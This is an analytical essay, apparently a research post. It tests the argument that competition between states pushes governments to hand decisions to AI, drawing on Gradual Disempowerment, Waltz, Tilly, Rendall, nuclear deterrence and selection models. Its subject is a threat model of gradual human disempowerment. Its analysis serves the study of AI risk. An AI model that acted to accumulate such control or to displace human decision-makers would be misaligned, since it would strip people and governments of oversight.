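# Selection among states by elimination or by unequal influence, and what it means for handing control to AI

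## The argument that rivalry forces states to delegate to AI

According to the displacement argument, states that keep humans in control of their decisions will lose out to states that hand those decisions to AI systems, so rivalry pushes governments to hand over control even if none of them wants to. The argument matters most to researchers who expect humans to lose control slowly, through many choices that each look sensible. These researchers have to explain why governments would not notice and stop, and competition is a large part of their explanation.

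The argument concerns delegation to AI, which goes further than adoption. *Adoption* is the use of AI as a tool while people still decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the pocket calculator as an older tool of this kind, since it took over arithmetic but a person still had to understand which sums were worth doing. *Delegation* is the handing of decisions to AI systems so that humans no longer make them or effectively review them. An officer who has four seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is still in the chain of command, but he has no time to review the choice, so the decision has in effect been delegated. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, described a similar change in the British monarchy in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Parliament and other bodies gradually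 took over the real decisions, and the king became a figurehead.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A state that delegates gains a military or economic advantage over a state that does not.
2. States compete, and no agreement among them restrains the competition.
3. States that have the advantage displace states that lack it.
4. Therefore human control over states disappears.

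Defenders of premise 1 usually cite AI's speed and scale. AI systems work without rest, and their owners can copy them for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a military commander whose adversary already has AI-enhanced command and control, and argues that competitors in this position cede control because they "cannot afford not to".

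For premise 1 to hold, a state whose machines make the decisions must outdo a state that has equally good machines but keeps people in charge of them. Some of the examples show only that refusing to adopt the machines is a disadvantage. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which makes the argument about companies, compares a firm that keeps human labour to a clothing maker that insists on manual looms. But the owner of an industrial loom still chooses what to weave and whom to sell it to. Kulveit and colleagues do claim that delegation itself gives firms an advantage. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind because AI systems would eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. This is a forecast, and they don't estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

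Premise 2 has firmer support. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the United States and China will race harder towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) as their wider rivalry grows. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes the AI race as effectively unregulated, limited only by money and physical constraints, and reports little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries. But a race to build AI does not show how much pressure the rivalry puts on everything else a government does, including whom it lets make decisions.

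Premise 3 is the weak point, because its verb has several meanings.

### States in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that states have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. People whom a state needs can refuse orders, strike or back a coup. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this dependence with the position of rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and can give their citizens less attention. Other states could come to resemble rentier states if AI produced most of the wealth, did most of the policing and soldiering, and drafted and applied much of the law.

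The paper lists three incentives for governments to delegate to AI. AI administration could be quicker than a human bureaucracy and, in the long run, cheaper. It could also be more obedient, since AI systems that a government successfully controls do not take bribes or build power bases of their own. These two incentives would exist even for a state with no rivals, so the displacement argument is only part of the paper's case. The third incentive is geopolitical competition. States would adopt AI to "maintain their relative power compared to other states", and countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation would be at a disadvantage against those "willing to give more power to AI systems".

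The pressure in that passage therefore comes from relative power. It mentions military applications, along with economic planning and diplomatic strategy, but not invasion, annexation or collapse. The paper later considers countries that give up some of the economic benefits of AI to preserve their alignment with human values. The danger it describes is that the most powerful economies might then belong to the states whose people are most disempowered. This is again a matter of relative power, since the countries that held back would still exist but have less influence.

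The paper's executive summary states more bluntly that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and adds, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The same sentence appears in the lay summary of *Position*, the version for a machine-learning conference, and neither summary explains what "displaced" means.

The sentence could describe at least four events. A minister who insists on human review might lose his post to one who does not. A state that refuses to delegate to AI might give in under pressure and survive. It might keep both its policy and its independence but become less important. Or it might cease to exist. The first reading fits the wording best, since the sentence's subject is decision-makers, but an argument about rivalry between states requires one of the other three.

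Related writing also blurs the difference between losing influence and being eliminated. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that online platforms that refuse addictive formats "become less influential or are simply outcompeted", treating the two outcomes as equivalent. They nearly are for companies, because a firm that loses enough customers closes, but states seldom cease to exist. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, distinguished the outcomes a little more clearly when he told 80,000 Hours that a group with a technological advantage will eventually either force the others to adopt the technology or take over their resources. But the others could lose their resources through war or through trade, and the difference is large for a nuclear-armed state.

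### Competition and the treatment of citizens

Duvenaud supports the argument with history. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and that freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective recipe for growth. As an example of military pressure, he cites Dafoe's account that Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s because musket armies, which needed men with some schooling, had become more competitive than knights and poorly armed peasants. The elite did not want a more empowered citizenry but gave way under competitive pressure. Duvenaud takes this as possible evidence that the process can run in reverse. Once machines do the producing and the fighting, a government that still lets its people take a meaningful part would be at a disadvantage.

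Duvenaud told the Prussian story in response to a doubt raised by Rob Wiblin, the interviewer. Wiblin was unsure that rivalry would be fierce enough to make a president or prime minister feel bound to take away citizens' political freedom, since the citizens would have wealth and every reason to defend their rights. Duvenaud granted that leaders might see the danger and coordinate in time. He had also conceded, when speaking of culture, that wealth and a shared global culture have greatly weakened an old form of selection, in which groups with a bad enough culture had to copy a more effective one or fall to a group that had it.

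The Prussian case does not show which pressure caused the change. A government that schools its peasants for war may fear conquest, hope to conquer, or be copying an army it admires. If fear of conquest drove the change, a state that no one can conquer has less reason to undo it. But that state can still fall behind economically, so pressure to grow could still give it a reason. Duvenaud does not separate fear of conquest from economic pressure. In the excerpts that Wiblin published with the interview, Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and invites historians, sociologists and economists to do better.

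Political scientists have begun to argue over whether competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by MacInnes and others, who hold that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about a reply to this claim, a game-theoretic model in which two powers with no other rivals reach a stable outcome while both still spend heavily on their citizens' welfare. If that result is sound, rivalry between two large states can leave room for policies that bring no competitive gain. This would bear directly on AI, where the United States and China lead.

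### How competition can change states

Much of this reasoning borrows from evolution. A report from CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI and national power in openly evolutionary terms. In its account, states adapt their institutions to a new environment in different ways and to different degrees, and gain or lose relative power as a result. The general process is *selection*, in which a trait comes to count for more because states that have it do better than states that don't. The looms are an example among firms, since mills with machines took the market from mills without them, and machine weaving became the normal way to make cloth.

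Selection among states can work through elimination or through unequal influence. *Elimination* is selection in which states stop existing independently because they are conquered, absorbed or dissolved. Poland was eliminated in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of it. Readers who know Kenneth Waltz, the international relations theorist who compared states to firms in a market, will tend to take "displaced" to mean eliminated.

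*Differential influence* is selection through unequal growth in states' wealth, allies, rule-making power and control of institutions, without any state being eliminated. Britain's share of world manufacturing output rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880, according to figures that RAND takes from the historian Paul Kennedy. (RAND labels these figures GDP, which overstates Britain's share of the whole economy because Britain industrialised early.) Britain's position then declined slowly, without conquest, as it failed to keep up with mass production elsewhere.

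*Emulation* occurs when a state copies a rival's practice because its leaders admire the practice or fear falling behind. After Prussia defeated it in 1871, France adopted Prussian-style conscription and staff training. Emulation requires only that leaders believe they are losing, so it can spread a practice to every state without selection or any change in which states are large or small.

### Nuclear weapons and the two conclusions

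A state has a *secure second strike* when it can answer any attack with nuclear weapons that the attacker cannot destroy first. Submarines on patrol are the best-known means, because an attacker would have to find all of them at once. Mobile launchers and hardened silos make the attacker's task harder still. In earlier wars, an army that won also took away the loser's means of hurting it. A government with a secure second strike can still destroy the victor's cities after losing on the battlefield, and if it is about to lose its country, it has little left to save by holding back. The threat can work even if the attacker is not certain of retaliation. Suppose conquest is worth *G*, retaliation would do damage *C*, and the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Conquest is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *C*. When *C* is the loss of dozens of cities, even a chance of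 a few per cent outweighs what any territory, factory or data centre could bring. This reasoning assumes that the attacker weighs gains against losses and that the weapons stay hidden, and it applies only to conquering the state that owns them, not to doing it lesser harm.

The United States and China, the states for which the displacement argument matters most, both have nuclear weapons, which makes them among the hardest states to conquer. If "displace" means eliminate, this removes most of the pressure to delegate to AI, at least for them, because such a state could keep humans in charge, fall behind, and still survive. But if the pressure comes through wealth and influence, or through leaders' fears, the ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack might barely reduce it.

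The answer also depends on whether the argument is meant to show that every state ends up delegating, or only that the states that delegate end up steering the world, whatever the others do. *Keep the Future Human* is concerned with the first, stronger conclusion when it says that if humans generally lost control, the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China and every other government would lose control of its own country. Kulveit and colleagues come close to the stronger conclusion in their summary and to the weaker one in their warning about the most powerful economies.

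A small example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose ten states each have a tenth of world influence, and four delegate completely while six refuse. The four then grow until they hold 90 per cent of all influence, but no state dies or changes its policy. Four in ten states still delegate. But if each state is weighted by its *influence share*, its part of the total influence that all states have over world affairs, the average degree of delegation, or *weighted delegation*, has risen from 40 per cent to 90. Six governments remain under human control, and their citizens may value that a great deal, though most decisions of worldwide consequence now come from the other four. One secure state that refused permanently would disprove the claim that every state delegates. To disprove the claim about steering, the refusing states would also have to keep a substantial share of influence.

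## The case that selection needs states to die

The claim that every state will end up delegating to AI depends on a process that no government can opt out of, such as conquest. A government can put up with relative poverty and decline to copy its neighbours, but it cannot choose to go on ruling a country that another state has taken. On the strict view of selection, competition forces a practice on states only by eliminating those that lack it, so it cannot do this where states no longer die. Few writers hold the view so strictly. Its parts come from economics, history and international relations, and most of the scholars who contributed them also allowed for selection through growth or imitation.

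### Firms that survive without calculating

Economists had long assumed that firms maximise profit. By the 1940s they had considerable evidence that managers could not work out their marginal costs and had other aims besides profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that economists did not need to assume that managers calculate. Under uncertainty every choice has a spread of possible outcomes, so telling a manager to maximise profit does not tell them what to do. To survive, a firm only has to take in more than it spends, for whatever reason, and "those who suffer losses disappear."

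Alchian's example is of travellers who pick their roads out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving after a while, even though none of the travellers knew. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, quotes a similar passage from the economist Stephen Enke, whose criticism had helped Alchian with his paper. Enke points out that the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than the ones dying outside.

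Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital will still have lower costs and a better chance of survival. As firms with higher costs close, the average firm uses less labour per unit of capital, though no firm has changed its methods. Delegation could spread in the same way. If a few governments had handed decisions to machines out of thrift or laziness, and the other states then died out, every remaining state would delegate even though no government had changed its mind.

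### From firms to states

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces the interest in uncertainty behind Alchian's reasoning to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. Kenneth Waltz later applied that reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), apparently without citing Alchian or Enke.

Waltz had a problem like the economists' own, since governments plainly do not calculate well. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) collects passages in which Waltz refuses to assume that states are rational and relies on selection instead. He argued that states that follow successful practices rise to the top more often, while the rest "fall by the wayside". Such practices include putting expedience before ideology, limiting dependence on other states and avoiding deals from which a partner would gain more. He also thought that states imitate one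 another, which is a separate mechanism. "Fall by the wayside" could mean that states die or only that they become unimportant, and the strict view takes it to mean that they die.

A theory of this kind describes populations, and Alchian warned that it would be "fatal" to read it as a theory of what any one firm will do. Mearsheimer thinks this ruins it for international politics, because a handful of great powers produce most of the outcomes, and a theory that cannot predict what they will do cannot predict the results either. He points to the 1930s, when Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to form an effective coalition against Germany, and Hitler came close to controlling Europe. The objection is also a problem for any forecast about AI, because only two states lead in AI, whereas Alchian's economist has thousands of travellers to study. A tendency that shows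 up over many trials is little help in predicting what either state will do.

History supports the view better than the analogy does. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." By his rough count, Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. To raise men and money for war, a ruler needed tax collectors, courts and supply offices, and he had to bargain with whoever held the wealth. The offices outlasted the war and made a larger one possible. Rulers who could not raise armies on this scale tended to lose their lands to rulers who could. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that this is largely why national states replaced city-states, leagues and loose empires.

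Poland fits the pattern. Under the *liberum veto*, a single deputy could block the parliament's business, and the nobles used it to keep the crown weak and the army small while Russia, Prussia and Austria built large standing forces. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 there was no Polish state. Poland's attempt to imitate its neighbours came too late and probably hastened its end, because they did not want a stronger Poland.

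Elimination is only part of Tilly's account, since most state-building took place inside states that survived, under rulers who feared conquest. Someone who thinks selection needs states to die would answer that this fear was well founded, because rulers could see what had happened to Burgundy or Poland. Without such examples, they would have had less reason to put up with the expense and tax revolts that came with state-building.

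Shiping Tang, a political scientist at Fudan University, gives elimination an even larger role. In *The Social Evolution of International Politics* (2013), he argues that it changed the character of international politics. When the world had many small, weak states, states gained from conquest, and those that did not expand were likely to be conquered by those that did. But each conquest removed one of the easier targets and made the conqueror larger. Eventually most of the surviving states were too big and too well organised for conquest to succeed often. Leaders gradually learned this from failed attempts, and the norm of sovereignty reinforced the lesson. Most states could then survive by defending themselves.

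If Tang is right, elimination makes further elimination harder, because it removes the most easily conquered states first. It can also continue until only one state is left, as in ancient China, where Qin absorbed the last of its rivals in 221 BC. Mearsheimer lists Qin with Rome among the few powers that achieved hegemony because no effective coalition stopped them. In modern Europe the process stalled with a few dozen states left, and nuclear weapons then made the strongest of them harder to conquer than ever.

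### What death does that decline does not

A declining state changes its ways only if somebody in it decides to. Its leaders have to notice the decline, blame the right policy and overcome the people who profit from it. They may fail at any of these, or they may not mind the decline. Rendall describes how Sweden dropped out of great-power competition after the seventeenth century and then had three fairly tranquil centuries. Conquest can end a policy even if its defenders never change their minds, as it did with the Polish veto.

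Decline is also reversible. Alchian's own example shows this, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that if the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers, who had stopped but not disappeared, can drive on. China was a victim of stronger powers in the nineteenth century and is one of the two strongest today. Dead states occasionally come back, as Poland did in 1918, but Poland took 123 years and returned without the *liberum veto*.

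The last difference is that death usually removes the practice along with the state. A country that keeps humans in charge and shrinks to one per cent of the world economy still has working ministries, trained officials and voters who expect to be consulted. Other countries can study how it governs or go back to its methods. After a conquest, the practice may survive only in books. But conquerors sometimes keep what they find, as the Manchus who took China in 1644 did with the Ming examination system and most of the Ming bureaucracy.

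A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the death rate. Let *r* be the number of states that refuse to delegate divided by the number that delegate. Suppose that no new states appear and none changes its policy, and that in each decade a fraction *a* of the refusing states and a smaller fraction *b* of the delegating states die. After *t* decades the ratio is

*r* × ((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))^*t*

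With invented death rates of 10 per cent a decade for refusing states (*a*) and 2 per cent for delegating states (*b*), the ratio of refusing to delegating states halves in about eighty years. If both rates are ten times lower, halving takes more than eight centuries, although a refusing state is still five times as likely to die as a delegating one. If both rates are zero, the ratio never changes. Refusing can therefore carry a severe relative disadvantage and still have almost no effect on the ratio, because elimination changes the ratio only when states die.

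### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose raised this difficulty about firms in a 1952 article on biological analogies. Animals and plants produce more offspring than can live, so most must die, and small advantages determine which. But in the passage that Rendall quotes, Penrose writes that nothing ensures "that more firms would constantly be created than can survive", and that competition is hardly so intense that only the best-adapted firms last.

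Later evidence supports her. Worker-managed firms respond to market shocks in ways that depart from profit maximisation, and many survive for decades against conventional rivals. They are rare, but Rendall cites research that attributes this to people seldom starting them, with no sign that they fail more often. Their workers may also be more productive, which would help offset the profit they forgo. Even so, a firm can evidently depart a good way from profit maximisation and stay in business.

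In *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Levallois recounts Penrose's second complaint, that the analogy left out human purpose and made the growth of firms seem inevitable. Penrose quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a rose that a gardener can produce only by sacrificing the early buds around it, and had called this a law of nature and of God. Late in life she became much friendlier to evolutionary economics, but her complaint applies to the displacement argument whenever its defenders treat selection as a reason to stop asking what governments might decide.

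The point about death rates applies more strongly to states than to firms, because modern states die much less often. Rendall notes that new states have far outnumbered the dead. The deaths cluster around the Franco-Prussian war and the two world wars, with long quiet periods between. Even during these waves, the states that die are not reliably the ones with the worst practices. Rendall cites John Setear, who asks whether Sweden and Switzerland conducted their foreign policies so much better than Norway and Belgium, which Germany overran. Survival depended heavily on geography and luck, so long survival by itself is poor evidence that the survivor did anything right. Alchian had also warned about luck, using a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel. If a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the early winner loses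 his lead, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years.

Defenders of the strict view can fairly reply that low mortality may mean selection has already eliminated the unfit. Weaving firms no longer go bankrupt for insisting on hand looms, because the firms that did so closed long ago. Similarly, states may seldom die now because the survivors all have tax offices and armies. That would explain what modern states have in common, but not how much they still differ. Rendall's examples of present-day survivors are Norway, Niger and North Korea, which are too different for a narrow set of practices to explain why all three survive.

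### Why the strict view should refuse Waltz's rescue

Waltz himself answered the objection by comparing great powers to the firms in an oligopoly, a market that a few large companies dominate. Such companies rarely go bankrupt, but "[t]heir fortunes nevertheless rise and fall", and the fitter ones are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply and builds a different theory on it, in which states compete for influence.

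Someone who holds that selection needs death should reject Waltz's reply, because it leaves out what made elimination compelling. A state in decline still exists and still has its old practices. It will change them only if its government decides to, and it may recover without changing them. Waltz may be right about which states matter most, but it doesn't follow that a state that refuses to delegate control to AI will be forced to do so or will disappear.

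If selection requires states to die, Penrose's objection still holds. The strict theory then applies only to times and places where states do die, and only if their practices are related to which ones die. It explains a good deal about Europe before 1900 and much less about the world since 1945. But it does clearly predict that where conquest becomes impossible, states with very different institutions should be able to coexist indefinitely.

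### What nuclear weapons do to the pressure

Waltz supplied much of the reasoning for applying this prediction to nuclear powers, although he did not put it in these terms. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he defines nuclear parity as both sides having second-strike forces, whatever the difference in the number or quality of their weapons. His example is China at the end of the 1990s, which had five to seven missiles that could reach almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. The missiles used liquid fuel and could not move, so they were vulnerable on the ground. But an American president who attacked them would risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if any had not been found. Waltz concluded that deterrence is much easier to arrange than most Americans supposed.

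In earlier centuries, a state that fell behind in wealth eventually fell behind in arms, which put it in danger. Waltz argued in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that nuclear weapons had weakened this link. A country with well under half the output of the leading economy could hold its own militarily if it relied on deterrence and wanted only to keep what it had. The richest country could not turn its wealth into military dominance over its nuclear rivals.

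Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, reached a similar position in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once both superpowers were sure they could retaliate, more or better missiles could not restore the old kind of victory, and falling behind in the arms race mattered far less than it had for Poland.

Both men knew that governments did not always act this way. Jervis complained in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that American planners kept looking for military advantages that mutual vulnerability had made meaningless. Rendall's more recent example is Russia, which went to war against Ukraine even though he finds it hard to see how NATO or the European Union threatened the survival of a state with such a large arsenal. These cases count against any forecast that secure states will relax, but they don't show that the states had to compete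 to survive.

Waltz himself might have resisted the full conclusion. In the same article of 2000 he writes that states may disregard the imperatives of power but "must expect to pay a price for doing so." He also calls it a structural anomaly for a country with a great-power economy to choose not to become a great power, and he expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons before long. Japan still has none a quarter of a century later, though American protection makes it an imperfect test. The states he has in mind had neglected their security and suffered invasion, loss of autonomy and dismemberment. A state with a secure second strike is already protected against the worst of these, so the remaining penalty is a loss of wealth or standing.

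### What follows for AI

Suppose one nuclear power hands its economic planning, logistics and diplomacy to AI systems and grows much faster as a result, while its nuclear rival keeps people in charge. If Waltz and Jervis are right, the faster state cannot use its lead to conquer the slower one. The slower state can watch the results for decades, adopt the tools that suit it and change its mind later. It may still delegate for the savings and obedience that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the threat of elimination would not force it to.

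This freedom lasts only as long as the deterrent does. A state that does not hand control to AI would still have to keep pace in the few technologies that could expose its submarines or disarm its missiles, and that might require adopting a great deal of AI. A deterrent against foreign armies also does not prevent a country from breaking up from within, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

Most states have neither nuclear weapons nor a formal promise of protection from a state that has them. For these states, nuclear deterrence does not weaken the argument from elimination. Its strength depends on whether a neighbour wants to conquer them and whether delegating control to AI would help keep that neighbour out.

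## The case that unequal influence is enough

A nuclear-armed state that falls behind can still lose wealth and standing, and Rendall bases his theory on that loss. He thinks states can survive easily but have a hard time remaining great powers. Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and Sweden all lost that rank but survived. He argues that a theory of selection should explain which states become and remain great powers, because those few states shape most of international politics.

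Prussia took the opposite course from Sweden. It rose through war, became the core of a united Germany, made two attempts to dominate Europe and ended in partition. A government should copy Sweden if it wants safety but Prussia if it wants influence. Some German leaders openly preferred influence. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the younger Moltke, chief of the general staff, complained that without a firmer line Germany might as well become a client of Japan, free to "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

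Rendall wants to explain this appetite for risk and does not discuss AI, but his reasoning applies to any trait that makes a state more influential. If handing control to AI is such a trait, a secure state could refuse to do it, survive indefinitely and still end up with little influence over world affairs.

### Fitness as expected influence

In biology, an organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce, and a trait becomes common when more organisms carry it. Rendall instead weighs actors by their influence. He cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who observed in 1982 that profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink, so the methods of the profitable firms account for more and more of an industry's activity, even if no firm closes. There are more corner shops than Walmarts, but the giants define the market. Similarly, more states resemble Romania than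 Russia, but states like Russia do more to shape international relations than all the rest together.

He therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He prefers influence to power because a state can leave its power unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars, and because a state can affect others without meaning to. Unintended influence matters for delegation because if a large economy let machines run its trade and lending, its partners would be affected whether or not anyone had planned it.

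Rendall says states can pass on their traits by "having babies" or by "having students". Babies are colonies that take after the parent, and they seldom become great powers. The United States, a former British colony, is the only indisputable case. Students are states that copy another's traits, and they matter more. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. The Germans copied it, and a united Germany then eclipsed France, so the trait prospered even after France had declined. Rendall concludes that nationalism both raised and lowered French influence, and that its greatest effect may have come through Germany.

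This definition covers both a state's own growth and other states' imitation of it. That suits his purpose, but the two need separating here, because imitation requires a decision by another government, whereas a state's share of world influence can fall without its government deciding anything.

Critics have called such theories circular, because if the fittest states are defined as the most influential, it is trivially true that the fittest gain influence. Rendall answers that fitness is a propensity to gain influence, which the outcome may not reflect. If a lion catches the faster of two gazelles, the slower one was lucky rather than fitter, and a state can gain influence by luck too. Fitness also depends on other properties, such as coal, administration or ambition, which an investigator can identify and test separately.

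The reply works in principle but is hard to apply to states. A biologist can measure how fast gazelles run before seeing which ones lions catch, while people who study great powers usually identify the decisive traits after they know who won. Rendall himself infers that the United States would not hold its present position without an expansionist culture, which is plausible but hard to check. To avoid circularity, someone who claims that delegation to AI makes states fitter would have to say in advance why and by how much.

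He also requires traits to be reasonably stable, because otherwise the states that carry them will have no consistent advantage for selection to work on. Genes provide this stability in animals. In states, he looks for it in lasting material resources and in *strategic culture*, by which he means a country's beliefs and preferences about international relations and the institutions that embody them.

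Even a stable trait can help for a while and then do harm. Extreme nationalism let Germany and Japan mobilise their resources in the 1930s and then united other powers against them. Delegating control to AI could also help and then harm a state if it gained for twenty years from systems it later could not correct.

### Military and economic competition

Dafoe reached a similar idea by studying technology. In 2015 he proposed "military–economic adaptationism", the theory that military and economic competition confines the joint development of technology and society to more or less fixed paths. He offered it as a mechanism for technological determinism, a label scholars had mostly used to dismiss one another's claims. He discussed the subject again in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

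He did not deny that people choose. He thought that those who stress choice and those who stress determinism can both be right, depending mainly on the scale. A ministry deciding whether a machine should approve benefit claims has real options. But across all states and a whole century, competition may reward one option so heavily that the others hardly affect the result.

The theory refers to economic and military competition together. A secure second-strike capability weakens the link between them, so the theory applies to nuclear powers only if economic competition alone can determine the path. However, a state can keep losing economically for a very long time.

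### Three ways for delegation to rise

Let *s* be a state's influence share and *d* its degree of delegation, from 0 if humans make all its main decisions to 1 if machines do. Weighted delegation is then

*D* = Σ *s* · *d*

Over any period, shares change, governments change their policies and some states may die. If no new states appear, the change in *D* is exactly

Δ*D* = Σ Δ*s* · (*d* − *D*) + Σ *s*(new) · Δ*d* − Σ *s* · (*d* − *D*)

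The sums containing Δ cover the states that survive, and the remaining sum covers the states that die. On the right, *s*(new) is the share at the end of the period, and every other *s*, *d* and *D* is the value at the start.

- **Share shifts**, Σ Δ*s* · (*d* − *D*): a surviving state gains or loses influence. *D* rises when states that delegate more than average gain share, or when states that delegate less than average lose it.
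- **Policy changes**, Σ *s*(new) · Δ*d*: a surviving state delegates more or less than it used to, and the change counts in proportion to the state's size. Emulation belongs here, and so does a government's decision to delegate simply to save money.
- **Exits**, −Σ *s* · (*d* − *D*): a state dies. If it delegated less than average, *d* − *D* is negative, and the minus sign turns its death into a rise in *D*.

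On the strict view, selection can force a practice on the world only by eliminating states. Rendall would also count shifts in states' shares of influence. Economists make a similar distinction when they measure how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from more productive firms growing, from firms improving, and from less productive firms closing.

Three hypothetical states illustrate the difference between selection by unequal influence and selection by elimination. State A delegates heavily to AI, while B and C keep people in charge of most decisions. In the first case, A's influence grows by 6 per cent a year and that of B and C by 2 per cent. In the second, A annexes C at once and imposes its own practice there.

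| | Delegation (*d*) | Share at the start | After 20 years of growth | After A annexes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40% | 59% | 60% |
| B | 0.2 | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | 14% | none |
| Weighted delegation (*D*) | | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

In the growth version, A gains 19 points of share, and its delegation is 0.36 above the average, which adds 0.068. B and C together lose 19 points, and their delegation is 0.24 below the average, which adds another 0.046. Average delegation therefore rises by 0.114, entirely because shares shift, since every state survives and no government changes its policy.

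In the annexation, C's exit contributes only 0.048 to the rise in *D*, while A's gain of 20 points of share contributes 0.072. Even here, the result depends on how A then governs C's territory. If A had kept C's way of governing there, as the Manchus largely did in China, A's average delegation would have dropped to 0.6 and *D* would have stayed at 0.44.

Twenty years of unequal growth therefore change weighted delegation almost as much as the conquest of a fifth of the world. The people of C fare far better under unequal growth, because they still govern themselves. They lose only relative position, and they become richer, since at 2 per cent a year B and C each grow by almost half over the twenty years.

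The arithmetic does not itself favour delegation, since *D* would have fallen if B and C had grown faster than A. The example assumes that delegation brings an advantage, and the 6 per cent figure represents that assumption.

The example also treats growth rates as fixed, though a state with a large share may be able to change them. To explain why democracy spreads and retreats, Owen (2016) borrows the biological idea of *niche construction*, in which a creature alters its surroundings in ways that favour its own traits, as a beaver does by building a dam. Rulers can do the same for their form of government, intentionally or not. If A used its 59 per cent share to write trade rules or technical standards that suited automated governments, B's growth might drop below 2 per cent and the shift would speed up.

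### How long it takes

Each year the ratio of A's share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.06/1.02. To hold 90 per cent of all influence, A has to raise that ratio from 0.4/0.6 to 0.9/0.1, which is a factor of 13.5. The number of years required is

ln 13.5 / ln(1.06/1.02) ≈ 68

If A grows at 3 per cent and the others at 2, it needs about 267 years. A reaches a majority much sooner, after about 11 years with the four-point gap and 42 with the one-point gap. How worrying these figures are depends on how large a share a group of states needs to steer world affairs, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

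A growth lead of four percentage points over many decades would be extraordinary among rich countries. China outgrew the United States by more than that for most of the three decades after 1990, but it started from a low base, and its growth lead shrank as it caught up. A one-point lead is closer to the ordinary difference between a well-run and a badly run economy. These times would be shorter if AI made growth accelerate.

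B would also face no obvious moment of crisis. After 68 years its share is below 7 per cent, but growing at 2 per cent a year, its people have nearly four times the output they started with. Its government might never feel that it had lost anything. A falling share therefore puts only weak pressure on B to delegate, which also helps explain how A could come to dominate without B reacting.

### Traders who never leave the market

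Financial economists have studied this kind of selection more precisely than scholars of world politics have. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, ask whether markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. The traders in their model never die or retire. They can only *vanish*, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) includes a simple case that can be described as a market in bets on the weather. Each day it either rains or stays dry, and traders buy claims that pay out in one event or the other. Each trader consumes a fixed fraction of her wealth and divides the rest between the two claims according to how likely she thinks rain is. The price of the rain claim then equals the average of the traders' beliefs about the chance of rain, weighted by their shares of total wealth.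 This is the same sum as *D*, with beliefs in place of delegation.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. One trader knows this, another believes the chance is 60 per cent, and they start equally rich. The price begins at 0.55. The second trader gains wealth from the first on wet days, but loses somewhat more on dry days than she gains on wet ones. After about 108 days she will typically hold a tenth of the wealth, and the price will be 0.51. She still trades every morning and has not changed her mind. Given enough time, her share of the wealth tends to zero and the price settles at 0.50, as it would if she had left the market.

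Selection therefore does not require elimination, at least when the quantity of interest is a weighted average. Blume and Easley also show that survival depends on both accuracy and patience, so a trader with poor beliefs can make up for them by saving more. In the weather example, the trader who overrates rain would roughly keep pace with her accurate rival if she carried over 98 per cent of her wealth each day and the rival carried over 96. A state that gave up some growth by keeping humans in charge might similarly compensate with higher investment or better schools. It would lose share only if its traits together did worse than its rivals'.

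Selection in these markets can favour only the traders already in them. If every trader is wrong, wealth flows to the one who is least wrong, and the price stays wrong. Likewise, states that hand control to AI could gain share without governing well, as long as they outgrew the states that refuse.

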